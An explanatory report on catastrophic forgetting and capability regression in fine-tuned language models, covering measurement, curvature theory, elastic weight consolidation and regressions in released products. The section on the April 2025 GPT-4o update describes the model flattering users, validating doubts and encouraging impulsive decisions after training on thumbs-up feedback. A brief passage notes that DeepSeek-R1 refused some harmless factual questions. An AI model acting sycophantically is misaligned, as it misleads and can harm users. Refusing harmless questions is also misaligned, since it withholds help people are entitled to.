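# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned language models, and whether lost abilities recover

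## What forgetting means and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on something new causes a large loss of its earlier abilities. Psychologists first described it around 1990, in small networks that learned sums and word lists. It became a practical problem for language models because developers train them in stages, and each later stage adjusts the weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) set by earlier stages. A company can train a model on legal documents and see no change on the usual knowledge tests, even though the model now handles other languages much worse.

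Capability regression, a broader term than forgetting, means a measured drop in one ability between two versions of a model, whatever the cause. Users who get worse answers from a released product cannot tell which change caused them, because the developer may have changed the training, the hidden instructions and the software around the model all at once. To call a regression "forgetting", researchers need to run the same test under the same conditions on a checkpoint from before the new training and one from after it.

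### The addition experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the founding experiment in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it got all of them right, then trained it only on the 17 "twos" sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the field's first decade, reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% by ten rounds, and to zero by 15.

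Forgetting in neural networks is called "catastrophic" to distinguish it from forgetting in people, who lose old material gradually as they learn new material. Barnes and Underwood (1959) had volunteers learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list slowly. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of this task and found that it retained almost none of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that left people remembering half. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in a range of networks trained on items in sequence.

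It remained unclear how general the result was. French attributed the forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, which reran the ones and twos experiment much later, instead attributes the forgetting to the particular design McCloskey and Cohen chose and argues that a different design avoids it.

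Researchers also disagreed early on about how to measure forgetting, and they have never fully settled the question. The first studies counted an old item as forgotten if the network's output was no longer close enough to the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed timing how long the network took to relearn the item instead, an idea they took from the nineteenth-century memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus. French reports that, by this measure, many networks that seemed to have lost everything had not, because a little retraining brought the old associations back very quickly. Later work found other cases in which a little retraining did not bring them back quickly.

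### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model starts with random weights. In pretraining, its developers adjust these weights using an enormous collection of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues text but still has to learn to answer questions and follow instructions. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model is generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. All training after pretraining is called post-training. This report uses "fine-tuning" broadly to mean any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks.

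Most companies reveal little about these stages. The Allen Institute for AI published all of them for its Olmo 3 models, including the data and the intermediate checkpoints, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering, then a short stage on long documents. To turn the base model into one that reasons step by step, they used three kinds of post-training:

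- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model sees example answers, and training makes each token of those answers more likely.
- Preference optimisation, by the common method called DPO. The model sees pairs of answers to the same request, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.
- Reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces its own answers, a checker or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

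For the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, the base stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Post-training, which can damage the abilities learned in those stages, took about nine days, including several runs of each stage with different settings.

Specialised fine-tuning happens at several points. Often an outside company adapts a finished model to its own field. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with seven finished models and legal or medical training data. The developer of a base model may also continue pretraining it on one kind of text, as Alibaba did with code to make Qwen2.5-Coder. Increasingly, laboratories also specialise models within the main training pipeline, training for mathematics, then tool use, then other skills. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "see-saw" effect in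 which improving one skill makes others worse. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, warns that training for separate goals in sequence can gradually weaken earlier abilities. The model's developers added a final stage to recover them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) publicly reproduced such a sequence in *ACLArena*. They trained one base model in four stages: mathematics, web search, customer service for an online shop, and instruction following. After each stage, they tested it on all four skills. The scores are percentages.

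| Latest training stage | Mathematics (AIME26) | Search (NQ) | Customer service (τ³-Retail) | Instruction following (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Customer-service training returned the mathematics score to the base model's level and cut the search score by about two thirds. Thede and colleagues call a relative drop of more than 20% catastrophic, and both losses were much larger. A fall from 50% to 39% would qualify, although it is only 11 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tried only one order of stages, so we can't tell from the table whether customer-service training is unusually destructive or did this much damage because of when it came in the sequence.

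The last row is unusual because training on instruction following more than doubled the search score, from 14.6 to 33.5. Researchers use the term "backward transfer" for an improvement on an old task that results from training on a new one. Instruction-following training is very unlikely to have retaught the model to search, so the model had probably kept some of that skill through the customer-service stage, despite the earlier drop in its score.

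### What a lower score can mean

A model that used to answer a question correctly and now gets it wrong may have lost the knowledge. In this case, called erasure, the weights no longer hold the fact or skill, and the model can recover it only by learning it again.

A model may also fail to retrieve knowledge that its weights still hold. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, named this spurious forgetting. They propose that many drops in performance reflect a decline in "task alignment", roughly the link between a kind of question and the stored knowledge that answers it, and that the knowledge itself is often intact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then on biographies of new people only. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, then partly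 recovered, although none of those facts reappeared in the training data. Palit and colleagues conclude that accuracy at a single moment cannot distinguish knowledge the model fails to retrieve from knowledge that has been erased. Telling them apart requires a further test, such as a different prompt or brief retraining.

The remaining possibility is a change in default behaviour. The model could still give the right answer, but it now refuses, answers too briefly or ignores the format that the test requires. Thede and colleagues organise their tests around this problem. They separate what a model can do under ideal prompting (CAN), what it tends to do unasked (WILL) and how reliably it carries out instructions about such things as format and tools (HOW). After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and by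 0.7% on a standard instruction-following test. But its performance across languages fell by 16.4%, and its measure of verbosity fell by 4.3%. The first two tests alone would not have shown these changes.

Whether a change in defaults counts as a loss depends on the user. Thede and colleagues define forgetting broadly, as any systematic drift that harms abilities, behaviour or reliability, but they concede that some drift is a trade-off that suits one application and not another. For example, a law firm may want shorter answers, but would rarely want the model to refuse a harmless question.

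When software scores a model's answers, a change in how the model responds can look like a loss of knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* with models that had extra training on code. Asked in the ordinary chat format who was president of the United States, such a model might answer and then continue into program code, often with the answer somewhere inside it, and the software had difficulty extracting the answer. The code models therefore seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Most of this apparent forgetting disappeared when Harmon and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompt to demonstrate the format, without changing the weights.

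Hidden knowledge and changed habits are not sharply separated, and the code models could count as either. The distinction still matters for repair. A better prompt or more lenient scoring may be enough to fix a formatting problem, and brief training may restore access to knowledge that the weights still hold. Restoring erased knowledge requires the original data or an equivalent.

### Counting losses item by item

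Most studies report forgetting as a fall in average accuracy, which can miss a good deal of it. Suppose a model forgets one American president and learns another. The average stays put, but anyone who needs the forgotten name is worse off. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the two checkpoints question by question. Each question was either right or wrong before the training and is either right or wrong after it, which gives four combinations. Two of them involve a change:

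- Forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong.
- Backward transfer, BT, is the share that go from wrong to right.

The change in average accuracy equals BT minus F, so large losses and large gains can cancel and leave the average almost unchanged. Harmon and colleagues show this by comparing the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with the general base model it came from. Forgetting looks small when they compare averages, but counting individual questions reveals a moderate amount.

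Multiple-choice tests complicate the count, because a model that does not know an answer can still hit on it. A lucky guess before the training and an unlucky one afterwards looks exactly like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. Random picks go wrong k − 1 times for every time they go right, so the share of lucky guesses is the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1. Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives the forgetting that they attribute to chance:

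F_chance = ((1 − pre) / (k − 1)) × (1 − post)

Here "pre" and "post" are the accuracies before and after training. The corrected figure is F minus F_chance, or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right on a 1,000-question test, with four options each, both before and after fine-tuning. But 100 questions have gone from right to wrong and another 100 from wrong to right, so F and BT are both 10%. Before fine-tuning, the model got 30% of the questions wrong, which implies that another 10% were lucky guesses (30% divided by 3) and that it really knew 60%. F_chance is 10% times 30%, or 3%. Subtracting that from F leaves 7% of the test, which is nearly one in eight of the questions the model knew before fine-tuning.

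The estimate of 7 points is probably too high, because the formula applies the overall error rate of 30% to the lucky guesses. If the model still does not know those answers after the training, it will guess again, and random guesses among four options are wrong 75% of the time. Chance would then account for 7.5 points, leaving only 2.5. Real models do not guess at random, however, and one that favours the same option every time will produce fewer accidental changes than either calculation assumes. Running the unchanged model through the test twice and counting how many answers change would be a useful check, especially since Harmon and colleagues used a setting that adds some randomness to each answer.

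Even a perfect correction for chance would not identify the cause of a loss. Harmon and colleagues, who applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, point out that F may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has. Gains can also be misread. A base model often needs a carefully built prompt to answer a question at all, but after instruction training it responds to a plain one, so part of the improvement in BT comes from knowledge the model already had.

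## Why learning one thing can damage another

A single training step usually changes nearly all of a network's weights. Each step on a new task B lowers B's loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. Nothing in the step controls the loss on an older task A, so that loss can rise.

### Gradients and curvature

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Call the two tasks' gradients g_A and g_B. Gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts a small multiple of g_B from the weights, and the size of that multiple, η, is the learning rate. To find the effect on A, multiply each weight's change by A's slope for that weight and add up the results. That sum is a dot product:

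change in A's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

If the dot product is positive, the step on B also improves A, which is backward transfer. If it is negative, A gets worse.

Once a model has fully learned A, however, A's loss is near a minimum and its slopes are close to zero. The dot product is then close to zero as well, so the formula predicts no damage from any B. This holds only for the first tiny step. As the weights move away from the minimum, A's loss curves upward, and a second term takes over:

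damage to A ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ

Here Δ is the total change in the weights, and H (the Hessian) is a matrix that describes how sharply A's loss curves in each direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, split this expression into two factors, the squared distance the weights move and the curvature along the path. Doubling the distance in a given direction quadruples the damage, but a long move in a flat direction may do no damage.

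### An example with two weights

A toy model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and answers an input (x₁, x₂) with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is a single example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. Task B is the input (0.6, 0.8) with target 0. Starting from weights (0, 0), training on A gives (1, 0), which solves A exactly but outputs 0.6 for B.

Gradient descent on B makes the smallest weight change that fits B, which is along B's input vector. That change is −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48), so the weights become (0.64, −0.48) and the prediction for A falls from 1 to 0.64. The table shows what happens if training then alternates between the tasks.

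| Step | Weights | Prediction for A (target 1) | Prediction for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fit B | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Refit A | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.216 |
| Refit B | (0.870, −0.653) | 0.870 | 0 |
| Refit A | (1, −0.653) | 1 | 0.078 |
| Limit | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

Each round leaves 36% of the previous round's error. All of the damage to A comes from the fall in w₁, because the second component of A's input is zero, so changing w₂ doesn't affect A's loss. The curvature formula is exact in this simple model and, with half the squared error as the loss, gives ½ × 0.36², or about 0.065.

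The model forgot A even though it had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, −0.75) solve both. Training on B moved the weights to the nearest solution of B, which lowered a weight that A depends on. With only one weight, no value would solve both tasks, and alternating between them would move the weight back and forth forever.

Relearning A is also faster than learning it the first time. The error on A was 1 at the start and only 0.36 after training on B, so some of the earlier learning survived in w₁. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring this saving. Fast relearning does not show that the knowledge was intact, though, because retraining on A's example supplied what was missing.

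The model can also recover A without retraining on A's example. Suppose that after fitting B it trains on a third task, with input (0.8, −0.6) and target 1.25. The smallest change that fits this task moves the weights from (0.64, −0.48) to (1, −0.75), which returns A's prediction to 1. The third task overlaps with A and is consistent with it, so its target supplies the missing information. The search score that Wang and colleagues tracked also rose without further training on search. Recovery without the old data is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, unless the new data contain no information about the old task.

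Replay prevents the damage by keeping A's gradient in the update. As soon as w₁ drops below 1, A's example pushes it back up, and training on both examples together leads to (1, −0.75). The replayed examples don't have to be the original ones. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying text that a very small model had generated itself was enough to stop it forgetting earlier arithmetic and sorting tasks. But *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of data, that a model can still forget an old task while replaying all of that task's data, if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the old task's signal.

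*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives the general theory behind such examples, for linear models with more weights than any one task needs. Each fit moves the weights to the nearest point that solves the current task. With two tasks, the outcome depends on the angle between their inputs. In the example, the cosine of that angle is 0.6, and its square, 0.36, is the share of the error that remains after each round. Evron and colleagues found no forgetting when the inputs point in the same direction or at right angles. After one pass through both tasks, they found the most forgetting at angles in between. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) had already reported experiments with deep networks in which tasks of intermediate similarity interfered most.

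These results assume that a single, reasonably small set of weights solves every task. If B's input moved closer to A's while the targets stayed at 1 and 0, the damage would grow until the inputs became identical and the same input required two different answers. Training a model to refuse requests that closely resemble ones it should answer is close to this case.

Forgetting also depends on whether tasks repeat. If they do, in a fixed rotation or at random, forgetting shrinks towards zero. Evron and colleagues could also construct sequences without repetition in which the model loses almost everything it learned earlier, even though a single solution exists for all the tasks. Post-training in successive stages looks more like training on each task only once.

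### Elastic weight consolidation

If curvature determines the damage, training on B could avoid the directions in which A's loss curves sharply. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, built a method on this idea and called it elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to B's loss:

total loss = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)²

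Here w*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, Fᵢ measures how important that weight is to A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

Calculating the true curvature of a large network takes too much computation, so EWC takes Fᵢ from the Fisher information. For each weight, this is the average squared slope of the log-probability that the model assigns to answers sampled from its own predictions. Near a minimum, the Fisher information matches the curvature of the loss, and it requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one number per weight and leaves out how pairs of weights act together.

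In the two-weight example, A's Fisher values are 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The penalty holds w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ free, so training on B reaches (1, −0.75) without A's data. An equal penalty on both weights would protect A only by increasing the error on B. With λ = 1, it gives (0.82, −0.24), which leaves an error of 0.18 on A and 0.3 on B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then a series of versions of the same digits, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved the first version but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned many versions in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. They also tested ten Atari games,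 where a total score of 10 meant at least human-level play at all of them. With plain training, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned several games but did not match ten separately trained networks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title and also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

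One weakness of the approximation behind EWC is that it uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which is perfect for task A in the example but poor for task B. Once the model has learned B, moving the weights along (0.8, −0.6) does B no harm, while moving them along (0.6, 0.8) does the most harm possible. The true curvatures in those directions are 0 and 1, but the diagonal gives 0.46 and 0.54, so the penalty is nearly the same for a harmless change and the worst one. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measured the mismatch in a network, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match with the full Fisher matrix. The diagonal scored about 0.09, which is crude but better than the score of about 0.01 from treating all weights alike.

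Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimates of which weights mattered by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned one Atari game. Noise that avoided the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. They also changed only the weights that were completely irrelevant according to the Fisher information. This should have had no effect, but the score fell just as much as when the noise merely favoured less important weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights don't matter.

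Confident answers make it harder to tell which weights matter. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the slope of the loss for a correct answer shrinks in proportion to the probability the model leaves for other answers. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, the slope is scaled by 0.001, and the importance estimate, which squares the slope, is scaled by a millionth. The weights that the answer depends on most can therefore look unimportant. A better estimate of local curvature would not fully solve the problem, because the true curvature at that point is also small. The loss climbs only after the weights have moved some distance.

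The usual way of computing the Fisher values in this field adds further error. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), it is even cruder than a shortcut that optimisation researchers advise against. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) notes that EWC performs poorly when the model must infer which kind of task it faces, as a general chat model normally does. Using the full matrix would remove the diagonal's errors, but *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) observes that this is infeasible for language models. For a model with 7 billion weights, the matrix would have about 49 billion billion entries.

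### Why large pretrained models should forget less

The same theory gives two reasons to expect less interference in a large pretrained model than in the small networks of 1989. The first is that more weights allow more ways to solve a new task, and some of them are likely to leave the old task unaffected. Two random directions in a space of a million dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.001. Real tasks share structure, so their directions are not random, and this is only a reason for optimism. For linear regression on two tasks, though, Goldfarb and Hand (2025) proved in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* that enough surplus weights can by themselves keep the error on the first task low.

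Some early experimental support came from image classifiers. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned pretrained models on five categories of image and then on five others. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. They cite earlier work in which a network without pretraining lost close to 40%, or 20% with EWC. In larger models, the internal representations of different categories were also closer to right angles to each other, which fits the theory. But size gave no clear benefit to models trained from scratch, so extra weights alone were not enough to reduce forgetting.

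The second reason is that pretraining may leave a model in a flatter region of the loss, where the same change in the weights does less damage. Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, compared pretrained networks with randomly initialised ones of the same design. After training on later tasks, the weights of both had moved a similar distance, but the loss on the first task rose much less in the pretrained networks. On one sequence of five text-classification tasks, a pretrained model with no safeguard forgot less than a randomly initialised one that used replay (16.7 points against 21.6).

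Flatness is probably only part of the explanation for text. Mehta and colleagues measured how far the loss could rise within a small distance of the trained weights. Pretraining cut this rise from 2.1 to 0.1 on a set of image tasks, but only from 32.7 to 28.3 on the five text tasks. At twice the distance, it cut the rise on the text tasks from 213.6 to 129.0. The content of pretraining also mattered, since a 125-million-weight model pretrained on more varied text forgot less than a 336-million-weight model pretrained on less varied text. On a longer sequence of 15 varied tasks, even the pretrained models forgot severely.

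Experiments had disagreed about whether wider networks, which have more units in each layer, forget less. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found a large benefit from width, but Wenger and colleagues later found that longer training removed it. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), by Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, reconciles these results. In "lazy" training, a network learns by recombining features it already has, which hardly change, while in "rich" training the features themselves change. Graldi and colleagues found that greater width reduces forgetting only when it makes training lazier. When they kept the amount of feature learning constant as width increased, wider networks forgot as much as narrow ones. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds that width helps in the lazy regime when training stops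 early. Graldi and colleagues worked with small image networks, so it is uncertain whether these findings carry over to language models. If they do, size should protect a model better during a short, light fine-tuning run than during a long one that reshapes its features.

Longer pretraining does not always flatten the loss. Ramasesh and colleagues looked for harm from longer pretraining in their image models and found none. But Watts and colleagues found that in language models of 20 to 150 million weights, the loss became steadily more curved in the direction of later fine-tuning as pretraining went on, and standard models became more fragile. Pretraining can therefore make a model much more robust than one with random initial weights, even though the final part of pretraining removes some of that robustness.

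Watts and colleagues then trained models with a method that leads to flatter regions of the loss surface by computing each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Fine-tuning on code raised the general-text loss of a 60-million-weight model trained this way by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a normally trained one that did equally well on code. In a billion-weight model, a short phase of this training reduced forgetting by 31% after later fine-tuning on mathematics, but did not help after fine-tuning on music data. These experiments are stronger evidence for the curvature account than a comparison between pretrained and random networks, because they change only how the model was pretrained. They cover supervised fine-tuning, and Watts and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

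### Limits of the theory

Both formulas are approximations for small changes, and fine-tuning often makes larger ones. Watts and colleagues found that the curvature formula usually predicted more damage than they measured, so it worked better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast. The gap between predicted and measured damage grew with higher fine-tuning learning rates and longer pretraining.

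Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to forecast the loss of individual facts. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. For each fact, they measured how small changes to the weights affected the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. Predictions based on these measurements correlated almost perfectly with the effects of new small changes (0.974 to 0.998), but five preregistered forecasts of forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the predictions.

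They could still identify some facts as safe. If a fact's measured sensitivities changed little during a trial run, relative to how far the fact was from being lost, they could put its chance of being forgotten below 5%. That limit held in all 112 conditions they tested. But most of these runs lasted only 40 steps and used plain gradient descent. Under Adam, a more elaborate method whose variants are standard for language models, the effect of a nudge stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

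Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show whether fine-tuning had erased a model's knowledge or only blocked access to it, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs. Suppose a model answers each of many questions by multiplying a strength stored for that one fact by a gate that all the facts share. At first every number is 1. Setting the gate to zero reduces every answer to zero, and so does setting all the stored strengths to zero. Both changes raise the loss by the same amount, and the curvature formula predicts the same damage for each.

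In the model whose gate is at zero, retraining on a single fact by gradient descent raises the gate and brings all the other answers back to about 79% of their old strength. In the model whose stored strengths are at zero, the same retraining restores only that fact, and the other answers stay at zero until the model is retrained on their examples.

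## Regressions reported in released AI products

Outsiders rarely have the checkpoints needed to test a commercial model for forgetting, so most evidence of regressions comes from company statements, benchmark scores and users' complaints. One of the oldest cases is also one of the clearest because OpenAI published scores from before and after the training stage that caused the regression.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

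In 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with a second model that predicted how human raters would score each answer. People much preferred the new model's answers, but reinforcement learning lowered its scores on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning ability given up to make a model behave as people want.

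To reduce the tax they used a form of replay, and trained the model to maximise this quantity:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the reward, and π is the probability that the model assigns. The β term penalises the model for moving away from its supervised fine-tuned version, π_SFT. The average of this term is the KL divergence between the two. In the last term, z is a passage of pretraining text, so a positive γ rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well. Setting γ to zero gives reinforcement learning without replay.

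Increasing either β, the weight on the penalty for diverging from the starting model, or γ, the weight on pretraining text, should limit forgetting, and Ouyang and colleagues compared the two. Raising β to 100 times its default value greatly reduced the model's reward and still did not fully restore its reading-comprehension scores. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the drops in score on all the tests with little loss of reward, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Pretraining text probably worked better because it covers a much wider range of material than the reinforcement learning prompts, which are the only text on which the β penalty compares the two models.

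These comparisons follow one model through one stage of training, so they are good evidence that the training caused the losses. They don't show how to reverse a loss, because OpenAI mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning to prevent losses and did not try to repair a model that had already got worse. Other researchers later reduced the losses by averaging the model's weights from before and after alignment training.

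### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 using only their answers. In the first results, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

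The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that could not recognise primes would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The result for programs had a similar explanation. The June version had started to surround its code with formatting marks that look tidy in a chat window but stop the text from running as a program. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

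Chen and colleagues then repeated the prime test with equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about chance level. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this test, so the March version seems to have had more skill than Narayanan and Kapoor credited it with. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. That part is also a change in behaviour, since a model that skips the steps may still be able to do them.

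Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes can matter a lot to users. A company's product that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working in June, even if the code itself was as good as before.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its sibling

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 was much better at mathematics than V3, the company's general chat model, but DeepSeek reported that R1 was worse at calling outside software functions, holding conversations over several turns, doing complex role-play and producing JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

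R1 also did worse than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with 63.7% correct against 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed this mainly to safety training, which had made R1 refuse some of the questions, and reported that R1 could score over 70% without it. R1 had therefore probably kept the knowledge needed for this test.

DeepSeek made the V3 chat model and R1 from the same base model, using different post-training for each. R1's other weaknesses relative to V3 may therefore not be cases of forgetting. For example, R1 may never have learned to produce JSON as well as V3 did.

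DeepSeek's next version of R1, released in May 2025, added support for function calling and JSON output. The company said it had built this version on the same V3 base model and used more computation in post-training. It did not make clear whether it had continued training the January model or started again from the base. If it started again, the new version shows that a model can have these skills and still reason well, but does not establish whether the January model could have recovered them.

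### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI fixed a regression in April 2025 by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

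OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably added to the sycophancy.

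In OpenAI's usual tests, the new version's benchmark results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive reactions and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt required no training, so if the new prompt worked as OpenAI intended, GPT-4o could still give more balanced answers after the update, and the update had mainly changed its default behaviour.

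By OpenAI's account, the training appears to have rewarded the unwanted behaviour, so forgetting is a poor description of the cause. The sycophantic April version of GPT-4o also may not have been trained from the version it replaced. OpenAI wrote that each major update to GPT-4o involves new post-training, and that its post-training begins with a pretrained base model. If the April version began there too, the two versions were trained separately from the same base model, as R1 and V3 were.

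The rollback restored good behaviour by discarding the new weights, so it provides no evidence that a sycophantic model can recover. Flattery has remained a problem in later models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, includes an October 2026 update that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for ChatGPT users with no paid plan or the cheapest one.

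### Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025

Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in less than three months. It presented the second, in May 2025, mainly as an improvement in programming. On WebDev Arena, where people vote on which of two models has built the better web application, the new version gained 147 points, according to Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The announcement mentions no losses. But Google's published scores for the three versions, in percentages, show a dip in several other areas:

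| Test | March | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.7 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.0 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.9 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 81.7 | 79.6 | 82.0 |

Over the same period, from March to May, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 70.4% to 75.6%. The losses were small. AIME has only 30 questions, so a fall of 3.7 points is about one question. Four falls are more convincing than any one of them, but the pattern is far weaker than the collapses researchers have produced by training models on one skill at a time.

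Google said the June version reversed these regressions, and all four scores in the table rose above their March levels. Google also said it had improved the style and structure of the answers after feedback on the May version. The June version gained 24 points on LMArena, where people vote on chat answers, and 35 on WebDev Arena.

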